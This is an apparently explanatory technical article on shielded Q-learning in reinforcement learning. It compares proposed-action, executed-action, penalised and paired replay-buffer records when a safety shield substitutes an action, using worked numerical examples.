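# What a Shielded Q-Learning Agent Should Store When Its Action Is Replaced

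## How a shielded Q-learner acts, and what it can record

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the *learner*, by trial and error. At each time step, the learner observes the *state* of its environment and selects an *action*. The environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. Over many steps, the learner adjusts its choices to collect more reward. Outside a simulator this has a serious drawback, because the learner finds out that an action is disastrous by trying it. One remedy is a *shield*, a program that checks each action the learner proposes and, if it is unsafe, executes a safe one instead.

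Many learners store a record of each step and train on it later, often several times. When a shield intervenes, the environment responds to a different action from the one the learner selected, so the designer has to decide which action to record and with what outcome. Q-learning is a good method for studying this decision because its arithmetic is short enough to do by hand.

### Q-learning and its stored records

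A reinforcement learner tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives one step from now contributes 9. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. A learner with correct action values can act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in its current state.

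Q-learning estimates these values from experience. Suppose action a in state s has just produced reward r and next state s′. The learner then changes its estimate as follows:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here η is a step size, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. The *target*, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best continuation, as the learner currently estimates it. If the step ends the *episode* (one run of the task from start to finish), there is no continuation and the target is r alone. Implementations handle this case with a yes-or-no flag, "done", as Murphy explains in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

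An example problem has two states, A and B, and a discount factor of γ = 0.9. In A the learner has three actions. "Wait" leaves it in A with reward 0, "walk" takes it to B with reward 0, and "jump" ends the episode with reward −100. In B the only action is "walk", which ends the episode with reward 10.

We ignore "jump" for now, start every estimate at zero, and set η to 1, so each update replaces the old estimate with the target. Walking in B gives a target of 10. The next time the learner walks in A, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it then waits in A, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, because the best move after waiting is still to walk, one step later. Q(A, walk) = 9 and Q(A, wait) = 8.1 are the correct values, so further updates don't change them. But the target for waiting uses the maximum estimate over all actions in A, including "jump", so Q(A, wait) stays at 8.1 only as long as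 the estimate for "jump" is at most 9.

The update does not depend on why the learner took action a. The action may have been its best guess, a random exploratory move, or the choice of a much older version of the same learner. Methods with this property are called *off-policy*. They can learn the values of the best policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions) from data that some other policy produced. An *on-policy* method such as SARSA replaces the maximum in the target with the value of the action the learner will take next, so it learns the value of its current behaviour, including its exploratory mistakes. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh et al., 2000) describes the distinction using "hypothetical actions", meaning that off-policy methods may update on actions the learner did not execute. In Q-learning, the hypothetical action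 is the a′ inside the maximum.

This freedom has a limit, and much of the trouble with shields comes from it. It doesn't matter who chose the action in a record, but r and s′ must be what that action brings about in s, because the update treats them as a sample of its results. Murphy states that Q-learning provably reaches the correct values if it keeps a separate table entry for every state and action, its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. A shield conflicts with the last condition because it is meant to prevent some actions from ever happening.

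A table is impractical when the state is, say, a screen image. A *deep Q-network*, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network that takes in the state and outputs an estimate for each action. Mnih and colleagues introduced the method in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). Their learner keeps its most recent steps in a *replay buffer* and trains on records drawn from it uniformly at random, which breaks up the correlation between consecutive steps of a game. The stored steps come from earlier settings of the network, so the training method has to be off-policy, and Mnih and colleagues give this as their reason for choosing Q-learning. Each training step adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the target. In the usual version, a second copy of the network, held at older settings for a while, supplies the target so that it doesn't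 shift with every update.

A *record* is one entry in the replay buffer, containing the state, action, reward, next state, and a flag for the end of the episode. The buffer makes a misleading record more harmful because the learner may train on it repeatedly until newer records replace it.

### One step with a shield in place

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) added shields to this loop in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They compute the shield before training starts, from a formal statement of what must never happen and a coarse model of the environment. In one example, a water tank holds 100 litres, water can flow in at up to 2 litres per second, and the valve has to keep any new setting for at least three seconds. The shield refuses to open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Opening it then would not cause an immediate overflow, but the valve might not be able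 to close in time to prevent one. So an action can count as "unsafe" because of what might happen several steps later, even if it would have turned out fine.

With the shield placed after the learner, a single step goes like this:

1. The learner observes state s and selects an action a. This is the *proposed action*.
2. The shield checks a. In TempestPy, the software library that Pranger and Könighofer (2026) present in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, the check compares a risk with a threshold that the user sets. The risk is the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state after a, even if every later action is as safe as possible.
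3. If a passes, the shield forwards it. If not, a becomes a *blocked action*, and the shield executes a safe *substitute*, b.
4. The environment responds to the *executed action*, whichever of the two that was, with a reward r and a next state s′.
5. The training program writes something into the replay buffer.

Designers can choose the substitute action in many ways. Pranger and Könighofer leave the choice to the user and suggest a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action available, or the safe action with the highest Q-value. Another common option is to draw at random from the safe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the learner submit a ranked list. The shield executes the highest-ranked safe action on the list, and picks something else only if the whole list is unsafe. The substitution rule determines the outcome that the training program has to work with in step 5.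 Suppose the learner in state A proposes "jump", and the shield blocks it and substitutes "walk". The environment returns a reward of 0 and the next state B. This is good information about walking, but it contains nothing about what jumping would have done.

A designer can avoid the mismatch by placing the shield before the learner. Alshiekh and colleagues call this preemptive shielding, and later authors mostly call it pre-shielding or action masking. The shield determines the allowed actions from the state, and the learner picks one of them. The proposed action is then always the one executed, so there is only one action to store.

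*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes how a DQN can use the list of allowed actions. The learner explores by drawing only from the allowed actions, exploits by taking the best of them, and computes its target with the highest estimate among the actions allowed in s′. This highest estimate is the *masked maximum*. In the example, it is the larger of the estimates for "walk" and "wait", so the value of "jump" in A could be any number without affecting the target.

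The reasons for putting the shield after the learner are mostly practical. Pre-shielding needs a version of the learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. DQN has one, but where none exists the integration can be hard, as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues note in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Producing the list can also take a lot of computation, because the shield must check every action in the current state, whereas a shield behind the learner checks only one. Krasowski and colleagues point out that in complex, time-critical settings there may be time only for a prepared fail-safe action. A shield behind the learner fits any algorithm, including a finished policy that no longer learns. Pranger and Könighofer note this advantage but add that corrected actions can bias the learning signal.

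### What should the blocked action receive?

Alshiekh and colleagues give the learner the executed action and its reward, and the learner updates its estimate for that action in the normal way. This raises no problem, because that action produced the reward. They then discuss two answers to the question of what reward the blocked action should get.

One answer is to punish the blocked action with a negative reward chosen by the designer, so the learner finds out that the action is bad in this state without taking it. The other is to give the blocked action the same reward that the substitute earned. The learner's final policy can then easily include blocked actions. Alshiekh and colleagues do not regard this as a defect, because the shield replaces each of these actions with a safe one, so the learner never has to learn to avoid them. The shield therefore has to stay on after training. They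 conclude that it has to stay on with the punishment too, since punishment does not guarantee that the final policy excludes unsafe actions. The version they presented at the AAAI conference in 2018 drops the shield placed before the learner but keeps the one placed after it, along with the question and both answers.

Neither answer fully specifies the Q-learning update. Both set the reward, but the target also includes the value of the next state unless the record marks the episode as over. With a punishment of −1, the target for "jump" is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 if the record continues to B, and −1 if the record ends the episode. The same punishment can therefore make "jump" look nearly as good as walking or clearly worse than waiting.

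Later work disagrees about which action to store. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a shield placed after the learner can break the association between an action and its reward, and they advise assigning the reward to the action that the shield chose. This covers the executed action but assigns no reward to the blocked one. In the experiments in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), the system instead stores the proposed action in the buffer, even though it executes a fallback.

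### Four kinds of record

Krasowski and colleagues sorted the possibilities into four categories. The table gives their name for each beside a more descriptive one. Here a is the blocked action, b is the substitute, r and s′ are the reward and next state that b produced, and p is a negative number that the designer picks. The last column shows the step on which the shield replaces "jump" in state A with "walk". The table omits the end-of-episode flag, which in all four cases is the one the environment returned.

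| Name in Krasowski and colleagues | Descriptive name | Stored tuple | "Jump" blocked, "walk" executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| naive | proposed-action record | (s, a, r, s′) | (A, jump, 0, B) |
| adaption penalty | fictitious record | (s, a, r + p, s′) | (A, jump, p, B) |
| safe action | executed record | (s, b, r, s′) | (A, walk, 0, B) |
| both | paired records | (s, a, r + p, s′) and (s, b, r, s′) | (A, jump, p, B) and (A, walk, 0, B) |

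When the shield lets a proposal through, a and b are the same action, no penalty applies, and every row gives the same ordinary record. The choice of row therefore matters only on steps where the shield intervenes. There are no such steps when actions are discrete and the shield sits in front of the learner, so Krasowski and colleagues treat the naive and safe-action tuples as equivalent in that case.

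A "fictitious record" is any record for a blocked action in which the designer has made up all or part of the outcome, so the term is broader than "adaption penalty". Krasowski and colleagues make up only an amount added to the reward and keep the next state that the substitute action reached. A designer could also replace the whole reward, as Alshiekh and colleagues do with their punishment, or mark the episode as over.

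The two schemes do not match exactly. Punishing the blocked action, alongside the normal update for the executed one, amounts to paired records. Giving the blocked action the same reward as the executed one, alongside that normal update, amounts to an executed record plus a proposed-action record, and the table has no row for this combination. In their survey of earlier systems, Krasowski and colleagues classify the work of Alshiekh and colleagues as "safe action". That label covers the undisputed update for the executed action but not the update for the blocked one, which was in question.

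Krasowski and colleagues expect the naive tuple to help on-policy methods because it keeps the action that the current policy selected. The safe-action tuple credits the actual transition to the executed action, which the policy did not select, but off-policy methods can tolerate this. By that reasoning, a DQN, which is off-policy, should store the executed action. The reasoning is sound for the executed action, but it leaves open what happens to the value estimate for the blocked one.

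In the example that estimate is Q(A, jump). The values of "walk" and "wait" are 9 and 8.1 with or without the shield, because the shield never interferes with either. The value of "jump" depends on which problem the learner is meant to solve. In the *original problem*, which has no shield, "jump" has a value of −100. In the *shielded problem*, which treats the shield as part of the environment and proposals as actions, proposing "jump" has the same value as the substitute, which is 9 if the substitute is "walk". If the learner only considers allowed actions, "jump" needs no value. The stored records determine which of these numbers, if any, the estimate approaches. An estimate above 9 would make "jump" the learner's preferred proposal in A and, through an unmasked maximum, raise the estimate for "wait" above 8.1.

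## Theory: crediting the blocked action with the substitute's outcome

When the learner in state A proposes "jump" and the shield executes "walk", a training program that uses proposed-action records stores (A, jump, 0, B). This record is true of the shielded problem, where proposing "jump" in A leads to B with a reward of 0. A learner that trains on such records can therefore arrive at an optimal policy, provided that the shield stays on and keeps behaving the same way. The record is false for the original problem, where jumping from A never leads to B and incurs a penalty of 100.

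### One record, two problems

The shielded problem counts proposals as actions, and proposing "jump" in A does lead to B with a reward of 0.

Krasowski and colleagues write out the shielded problem in general form. Let T(s, a, s′) be the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′ in the original problem, and let R(s, a) be the expected reward. When the shield blocks a proposal in s, it draws the substitute b from the actions allowed there, with probability ρ(b | s). The shielded problem has the same states, actions and discount factor as the original one, but different transition probabilities and rewards:

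T_shield(s, a, s′) = T(s, a, s′) if a is allowed in s, and Σ_b ρ(b | s) T(s, b, s′) if a is blocked

R_shield(s, a) = R(s, a) if a is allowed in s, and Σ_b ρ(b | s) R(s, b) if a is blocked

The sums run over the allowed actions and become integrals when actions are continuous. The formulas generalise a construction from Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020). *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* covers a finite set of actions and a shield that picks uniformly among the safe ones, so ρ(b | s) is 1 divided by the number of allowed actions. The general version allows any fixed rule for choosing the substitute, including always choosing a single fail-safe action.

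A blocked step produces data exactly as these formulas describe. The shield draws b, and the environment responds to b with a reward and a next state. The proposed-action record is therefore a correct sample of the shielded problem, as long as its end-of-episode flag also comes from the substitute.

This view also removes an obstacle to convergence. The convergence guarantee for tabular Q-learning requires the learner to keep trying every action, which a shield prevents in the original problem. In the shielded problem, the learner tries "jump" just by proposing it, which it can do any number of times. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this arrangement "safe environment" reinforcement learning. It credits Hunt and colleagues with the point that the arrangement leaves the learning algorithm unchanged and so preserves any guarantees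 it had.

### A blocked action is worth the average of its substitutes

The formulas also determine what the estimate for a blocked action converges to. Write V(s) for the highest correct value in state s over all proposals, allowed or not. In the shielded problem, a blocked action a has the value

Q(s, a) = Σ_b ρ(b | s) R(s, b) + γ Σ_s′ Σ_b ρ(b | s) T(s, b, s′) V(s′)

Both terms contain the weights ρ(b | s), so everything that belongs to one substitute can go into one bracket:

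Q(s, a) = Σ_b ρ(b | s) [ R(s, b) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, b, s′) V(s′) ] = Σ_b ρ(b | s) Q(s, b)

The bracketed term equals the value of proposing b, because b is allowed and the shield would forward it. A blocked action is therefore worth the average value of its possible substitutes, weighted by how often the shield picks each one. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so a blocked action is never worth more than the best allowed action in the same state.

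V(s) is therefore the same whether the maximum runs over all actions or only the allowed ones. The values of the allowed actions then satisfy the same equations as they would for a learner restricted to those actions, as when the shield is placed before the learner. For a discount factor below 1, these equations have only one solution, so letting the learner propose blocked actions does not change the best return it can achieve. The shield may still lower that return compared with the original problem if it blocks an action that would have led to a higher return, but the choice of what to store does not affect this loss.

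Once the values are correct, the ordinary maximum and the masked maximum are equal, so a learner that trains on proposed-action records can use the standard target without a list of the actions allowed in the next state. The two maxima can differ earlier in training, while some estimates are too high.

Markgraf and colleagues prove a counterpart for continuous actions, with a shield that executes the allowed action closest to the proposal. They show that the optimal value is the same whether the designer treats the shield as part of the environment or part of the policy. The substitute now depends on the proposal, so ρ(b | s) becomes ρ(b | s, a), and the derivation above still holds. Since there is only one closest allowed action, the average has a single term, and the blocked action has exactly its substitute's value. Markgraf and colleagues call it *action aliasing* when many different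 proposals lead to the same executed action and earn the same return.

In the running example, the allowed actions in A are "walk", worth 9, and "wait", worth 8.1. The value of "jump" depends entirely on the substitution rule:

| Substitute for "jump" in A | Training target | Value of "jump" in the shielded problem |
|---|---|---|
| always "wait" | 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 8.1 |
| always "walk" | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9, a tie with "walk" |
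| "wait" or "walk" with equal probability | 8.1 or 9 | 8.55 |
| the allowed action with the highest value | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9, a tie with "walk" |

Under the random rule with step size η = 1, as in the earlier calculations, the estimate would switch between 8.1 and 9 forever. With a small constant η, it would keep fluctuating around 8.55. It settles at 8.55 only if η shrinks over time.

The danger of jumping appears nowhere in the table. If the jump cost 1,000,000 instead of 100, every entry would be the same.

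A blocked action ties with the best allowed action when every substitute the shield might choose is among the best allowed actions. This always happens in a state with only one allowed action, because the shield has no choice of substitute. Such states tend to be the ones closest to disaster, where a wrong move matters most. If the shield always brakes, blocked actions get low values wherever braking is a poor move, and the learner learns to avoid them. If the shield always executes the best allowed action, blocked actions get the same value as that action, and the learner doesn't learn to avoid them. Better substitutes therefore improve behaviour during training but, with this kind of record, produce a policy that depends more heavily on the shield.

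### Where the borrowed value does harm

While the shield is on, a tie is harmless because "jump" and "walk" both lead to B. A *greedy* policy, which always picks the action with the highest estimate, may propose either. Without the shield, one action earns 9 and the other −100, so a policy that chooses between them with a fair coin averages (9 − 100)/2 = −45.5 instead of the 9 it gets with the shield. This is why Alshiekh and colleagues require the shield to stay on after training. Experiments are needed to show how often trained learners propose blocked actions in practice.

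During training, the estimates can be worse than tied, with the blocked action ranked above its substitute. Suppose that every estimate starts at zero and that the learner, choosing at random among equals, proposes "jump" on its first two visits to A. The shield executes "walk" both times. On the first visit the target for "jump" is 0, because the estimates for B are still zero. The learner then walks in B and earns 10. On the second visit the target is 0.9 × 10 = 9. "Jump" then has an estimate of 9 and "walk" an estimate of 0, so a greedy learner proposes "jump" from then on. It walks from A to B every time, but the estimate for "walk" stays at 0 until the learner proposes "walk" while exploring.

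In the shielded problem this learner has made no error, since no policy earns more than 9 from A. But if someone removes the shield, the learner will always jump. If a designer instead restricts it to allowed actions, its estimate for the best of them will still be zero.

A second drawback of the proposed-action record is that the learner gets no information about the substitute. In the example, the step is a valid observation of what walking does, but the program files it under another action. If five blocked actions share one substitute, the learner has to learn the same value six times, once for each blocked action and once for the substitute. The ranked lists that Alshiekh and colleagues propose can reduce this repetition. If the shield refuses every action on the list, the learner can use the single step to update all of them and the action that the shield executed. This requires storing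 the executed action as well as the proposed ones.

A deep Q-network brings a further problem because it does not keep a separate entry for each state. Training it to output 9 for "jump" in A also shifts its output for "jump" in states that look like A. This may do little harm if the shield blocks the action in those states too. But suppose the shield allows "jump" in A′, a state that looks almost the same as A, because jumping there only wastes time and is worth 2. The network may start with an estimate near 9 for "jump" in A′, and the learner has to make some poor jumps before new records bring the estimate down. Those records then also shift the estimate in A. The network has to fit a sharp change in value at the edge of the blocked region, although the states on either side look alike.

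The equal values cause a different failure in learners with continuous actions. Many of these learners are *actor-critic* methods, in which one network, the critic, estimates values and another, the actor, chooses actions. Some improve the actor by shifting its action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. When many blocked actions have the same closest safe action, they all have the same value, so the estimate is flat across them and gives the actor no direction to move in. Markgraf and colleagues call this a flat-lining critic.

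They illustrated it with a quadrotor that has to balance. They fixed one state, trained a critic on random behaviour, and let a deterministic policy follow the critic's gradient for 50 steps. Without a shield, the policy reached the best action, which was safe. With the shield as part of the environment, it settled on an unsafe action. The shield's projection of that action onto the safe set was not the best safe action, so the learner missed the optimum even with the shield on. The theorem guarantees that the optimal value is unchanged, but not that a particular training method will find the best policy.

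A DQN is less exposed to this because it compares a finite list of values instead of following a slope through the action space. Markgraf and colleagues also point out that only a perfect critic gives a completely flat estimate, so an imperfect one may leave some slope to follow. Designers commonly restore the slope by subtracting a penalty from the reward, which makes the record fictitious.

### A shield with memory, and a shield that changes

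The averaging result assumes that the shielded problem is fixed. Alshiekh and colleagues state that this requires the shield to choose the substitute from a fixed probability distribution whenever the learner has submitted no safe action. The distribution may depend on the state of the environment, the internal state of the shield and the learner's proposals, but it must not change over time. The shield and the environment then form an ordinary decision problem, so any algorithm that converges on such problems converges on this one. Alshiekh and colleagues' own construction meets the condition in the simplest way, by using an arbitrary but fixed safe action for each situation.

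Their argument also assumes that the learner can observe the shield's internal state. Their water tank example shows why. To enforce the three-second rule for the valve, the shield has to track when the valve last changed. Suppose the tank holds 50 litres, the valve is open, and the learner proposes to close it. If the valve opened ten seconds ago, the shield lets it close. If it opened one second ago, the shield keeps it open. A learner that observes only the water level and the valve setting will store both outcomes under the same state and proposal. Their average depends on how often the learner proposes closing the valve too early, which changes with its policy, so the estimate has no fixed value to approach. Adding the time since the last switch to the learner's state fixes this.

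Alshiekh and colleagues describe one case in which the learner doesn't need this extra information. The safety rule has no memory, such as "never enter this region", and the current observation contains everything else the shield needs. The two-state example is of this kind. They also say that a learner behind a shield sees only the environment's state and need not know that a shield exists. This is an advantage for a policy that has finished training, but their convergence argument for a policy still in training requires more information.

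The rule of executing the allowed action with the highest current Q-value does not strictly meet the condition, because the substitute changes whenever the ranking of the estimates changes. This may be a mild violation, since the substitute stops changing once the ranking settles, but Alshiekh and colleagues' argument does not directly cover it.

A shield that changes during training violates the condition. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot et al., 2026) describes such a shield for cases where the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The program counts the outcomes of each action to estimate a range for each transition's probability, and by default it computes a new shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield allows an action if, in the worst case within the estimated ranges, the learner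 can still stay safe for the next 100 steps with a probability of at least 95%. If no action passes this test, the shield allows those nearly as safe as the safest one.

Before the first revision, nearly every action fails the test, so the shield mostly relies on the fallback rule. The first revision therefore changes the shield a great deal. In three of the five test environments, average reward dropped after such revisions and later recovered. Brorholt and colleagues explain the drop at the first revision by saying that "the agent effectively experiences a different environment".

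Outdated records cannot have caused these drops, because the learner in this study uses a table without a replay buffer. It selects the best allowed action itself and updates the estimate for the action it executed. The experiment therefore shows how much a revised shield can disturb a learner even when every update is correct for the original problem.

Brorholt and colleagues also varied the number of episodes between revisions and found that no interval suited every environment. In one, where the learner collects rewards near a gravity well, revising every 2,000 episodes instead of every 250 raised the final policy's average reward from −2.32 to 12.92, but it also raised the share of unsafe episodes from 0% to 8.2%. In another, where the learner has to avoid sinkholes, more frequent revision gave a higher average reward, 84.78 when revising every 500 episodes compared with 57.93 when revising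 every 2,000.

Storing proposed-action records in a replay buffer would give this learner a new problem, because each record reflects both the environment and the shield in force at the time. Suppose that state A has another action, "sidestep", which is really worth 2. An early, cautious shield blocks it and substitutes "walk", so the buffer fills with records that give "sidestep" a value of 9. Then a revised shield allows it. If the buffer still holds nine old records of "sidestep" for each new one, the estimate settles near 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3. A learner that has never proposed "walk", and so still estimates its value at zero, could keep sidestepping for a long time.

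Adaptive shields of this kind make such cases likely, because they often start strict and relax as data accumulate. The old records make an action look good just when the shield stops blocking it. If the revised shield wrongly allows the action, the consequences could be much worse than a wasted step.

The old records survive longer in a larger buffer. Krasowski and colleagues trained a DQN to stabilise a simulated quadrotor for 200,000 steps with a buffer that could hold 1,000,000, so the buffer never discarded anything. This did no harm because their shield did not change. If the shield had been revised halfway through, records from the first shield would still have made up half the buffer at the end of training. A program could avoid this by marking the steps on which the shield intervened and deleting their records at each revision. The other records remain true because the executed action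 was the one the learner proposed.

A shield that learns from the same data is also at risk. Brorholt and colleagues' program counts outcomes under the action the environment received. If it counted them under the proposed action instead, each intervention would add one of the substitute's outcomes to the blocked action's statistics. Wherever the two actions can lead to the same states, the blocked action would gradually appear as safe as its substitute, so a later shield might allow it.

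### Does Q-learning need a correction?

In their survey, Krasowski and colleagues write that Q-learning needs no adaptation when it trains on proposed-action records, and they attribute this finding to Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*. But Gros and colleagues argue for something close to the opposite. They study a shield that projects each proposed action onto the nearest safe one, and conclude that this is "detrimental" to Q-learning. They do not discuss storing the blocked action.

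The argument starts from a learner whose values are correct only for safe actions, because it never executes any others. Nothing constrains its estimates for unsafe actions, so an unsafe action may have the highest estimate in a state. The shield then replaces that action with the nearest safe one, which may not be the best safe one.

A dial with four settings illustrates the problem. Settings 1, 2 and 3 are safe and worth 9, 5 and 2. Setting 4 is unsafe, but the learner estimates its value at 12. The learner proposes 4, the shield executes 3, and the return is 2, although setting 1 would have earned 9.

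Gros and colleagues recommend choosing the highest-valued safe action and applying the same restriction when computing the training target, which means using the masked maximum. They do say that "no special care" is necessary, but only about SARSA, and they assume that the learner already selects only safe actions. This remark may be the origin of the claim in the survey.

The claim is still right about proposed-action records, but for a different reason. If the program records the outcome of setting 3 under setting 4, the estimate for setting 4 falls from 12 to 2, and a learner that also tries setting 1 comes to prefer setting 1. The loss that Gros and colleagues describe occurs when the learner's values don't account for the shield but its proposals still pass through it. With proposed-action records, the values already include the shield's effect. Tabular Q-learning then needs no correction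 if the shield is fixed, the learner can observe the shield's relevant state, and the usual conditions for convergence hold.

The remaining objection is that the values are wrong for the original problem. The learner's estimate for "jump" is 9, although actually jumping carries a penalty of 100. Whether this matters depends on how the values are used. They correctly predict the return from proposing an action with the shield in place, but they don't show which actions are dangerous, because they rank blocked actions by the quality of their substitutes. They are also a poor starting point for a learner that will work behind a different shield or without one.

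The objection applies even if the designer never intends to remove or change the shield, because a shield can fail. If its model is wrong or a sensor reports the wrong state, a dangerous proposal can go through. A policy that had learned to avoid "jump" would offer some protection. Training only on proposed-action records provides no such protection by design, and where the values tie, the policy may well be proposing "jump" when the shield fails.

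## Theory: storing only the executed action

An executed record pairs each outcome with the action that caused it. If the learner proposes "jump" in state A and the shield makes it wait instead, the program stores (A, wait, 0, A). This record is true of the original problem, because waiting in A gives a reward of 0 and leads back to A. But the buffer doesn't record the blocked proposal, so the estimated value of jumping in A has to come from another source.

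### Why the records stay true

The shield picks the substitute b before the environment responds, so the reward and next state are a fair sample of b's effects. The substitution rule ρ(b | s) affects how often b appears in the buffer, but not the distribution T(s, b, s′) from which the environment draws the next state.

Nor does it matter that the shield chose b and the learner did not, because Q-learning is off-policy.

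The one exception arises when the shield observes something that the learner doesn't. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) lists "hidden confounders" among the main difficulties of learning from stored data. These factors influence both the choice of action and its outcome but are missing from the recorded state. Suppose a car's shield has an ice sensor and substitutes gentle braking only on ice. Most records of gentle braking then come from icy roads, so a learner without the sensor reading will underestimate how well gentle braking works on dry roads. Adding the reading to the learner's state fixes this.

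Executed-action records also stay accurate when the shield changes. In the earlier "sidestep" example, old proposed-action records misled the learner once a revised shield allowed the action. If the buffer stores executed actions instead, those old entries are correctly recorded as walking. The program doesn't need to delete them, and they don't contradict the results of the first real sidesteps.

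The values that the learner computed from the records can still go out of date. Waiting in A is worth 8.1 only because the learner can walk afterwards. If a stricter shield blocks "walk" in A, the learner can no longer obtain that 8.1, even though every record is still correct. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022), whose method rebuilds the shield repeatedly during Q-learning, proposes a stricter permanent shield for use after training. This shield would block behaviour that the learner has not explored enough, so using it earlier would prevent exploration. A learner can adapt to a stricter shield by training further on the same buffer, provided that its targets account for the new restrictions.

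### The estimate that no record changes

Each update changes the estimate for the action in the record, and no executed record contains "jump" in A. In a table, Q(A, jump) therefore never changes from its initial value. But the learner still compares this value with the other estimates in A when it selects a proposal, and includes it in the maximum when it computes the target for any action that leads to A.

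Suppose the estimate for "jump" in A starts at 20 and all other estimates start at 0. The shield's substitute action is "wait", the step size is 1, and the learner is greedy.

1. The learner proposes "jump", which has the highest estimate in A.
2. The shield blocks the jump and waits. The environment returns a reward of 0 and state A.
3. The program stores (A, wait, 0, A).
4. The target for waiting is 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18, so Q(A, wait) rises from 0 to 18.
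5. The learner is in A again, "jump" still has an estimate of 20, and the cycle repeats.

This learner waits forever and earns nothing, although walking would earn 9. A smaller step size only makes Q(A, wait) rise to 18 more slowly.

Random exploration does not solve the problem either. If the learner picks one of the three actions at random on 10% of its steps, it walks on about one step in 30. It soon learns the correct values for walking, 10 in B and 9 in A. But 9 is less than 18 and 20, so it goes back to proposing "jump". Its average return from A is about 2.3. Without a shield, the learner would jump once, lose 100 and correct the estimate, so the mistake would do more harm but end sooner.

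Now suppose that the estimate for "jump" starts at 0, like all the others. The learner breaks ties at random, so it eventually walks to B and earns 10. The next time it walks in A, the estimate for walking becomes 9, and from then on it proposes "walk". If it waits while exploring, the target is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is correct. The estimate for "jump" is still wrong by 100, but this has no effect because it is never the highest in A. The same is true of any frozen value below 9.

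Starting at 0 works here because no allowed action has a negative value. If every step gave a reward of -1 instead, all the correct values would be negative, and 0 would be too optimistic. With a table, the designer can start every estimate below the lowest possible return, and the blocked actions' estimates will stay there. But the learner then tends to stick with the first allowed action it tries, because that action's estimate rises above the rest. It depends on random exploration to find better actions.

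A deep Q-network doesn't offer even this option, because it generalises between similar states. If the shield allows jumping in a state similar to A, and jumping there is worth 20, the network may also estimate jumping in A at 20, and no record from A will ever correct the estimate.

### The same error in learning from fixed data

This problem is well known in *offline* reinforcement learning, also called batch reinforcement learning, where an agent trains on a fixed set of records and has to estimate the values of actions missing from the data. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the resulting mistakes *extrapolation error*.

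They also showed that tabular Q-learning on a fixed buffer converges to the optimal values of an alternative decision problem constructed from that buffer. In this problem, if the buffer contains records of an action in a state, the action's outcomes occur as often as they do in those records. If it contains none, taking the action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to the action's initial Q-value estimate.

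In the example, the alternative problem has a "jump" that ends the episode with a reward of 20. Waiting once and then jumping is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 in that problem. The learner found this same value, so the update rule worked properly, but it solved the alternative problem.

Fujimoto and colleagues also split the error in an estimate into two parts, one from differences between the outcomes in the buffer and the real ones, and the other equal to the discounted error at the next state. For waiting in A, the first part is zero because the record is right. The error for jumping, its real value minus its estimate, is −100 − 20 = −120. If the learner's policy is to jump next, the error for waiting is therefore 0.9 × (−120) = −108. Direct calculation gives the same result, since waiting and then really jumping would earn 0.9 × (−100) = −90, while the estimate for waiting is 18, and −90 − 18 =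 −108. A correct record therefore doesn't guarantee a correct estimate for its action.

One of their experiments isolates the effect of a learner choosing its own actions. On a simulated hopping robot, they trained two copies of DDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous actions, for a million steps on the same records. One copy controlled the robot and the other only learned from the data. The copy without control did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the other copy's were stable. A learner in control that overestimates an action tries it and discovers the error, which a learner that only receives data cannot do.

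A shielded learner that stores only executed actions can correct its mistakes about allowed actions by trying them. It never executes blocked actions, so for those it remains an offline learner, however long it trains.

Recent work treats the maximum in the target as the main source of trouble. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it dangerous in offline learning because it can select an action that the data do not contain for that state. If the estimate for this action is too high, the error spreads to other estimates through their targets.

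With continuous actions, the maximum can favour extremes. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) reports that the recorded actions in several datasets averaged about 60% to 80% of the maximum possible size, whereas the actions a trained learner rated highest were almost always at the edge of the permitted range. Many shields block such extremes, like full throttle or a sharp turn, so a shielded learner may come to favour actions it can never test.

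Changing how often the learner trains on each record cannot repair this, so a fix has to address the missing action itself. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) notes that, in offline learning generally, reweighting the data does not recover state-action pairs that the data lack.

### Keeping blocked actions out of the maximum

The most direct remedy is to ignore the estimates for blocked actions. Krasowski and colleagues do this with the masked maximum, both when the learner acts and when it computes a target. With executed records, the full procedure is:

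1. In state s, obtain the list of allowed actions from the shield.
2. To explore, draw an action at random from the list. Otherwise, take the action on the list with the highest estimate.
3. Execute the action, and store it with its reward, the next state s′ and the end-of-episode flag. Also store the list of actions allowed in s′, or whatever the shield needs to reconstruct it.
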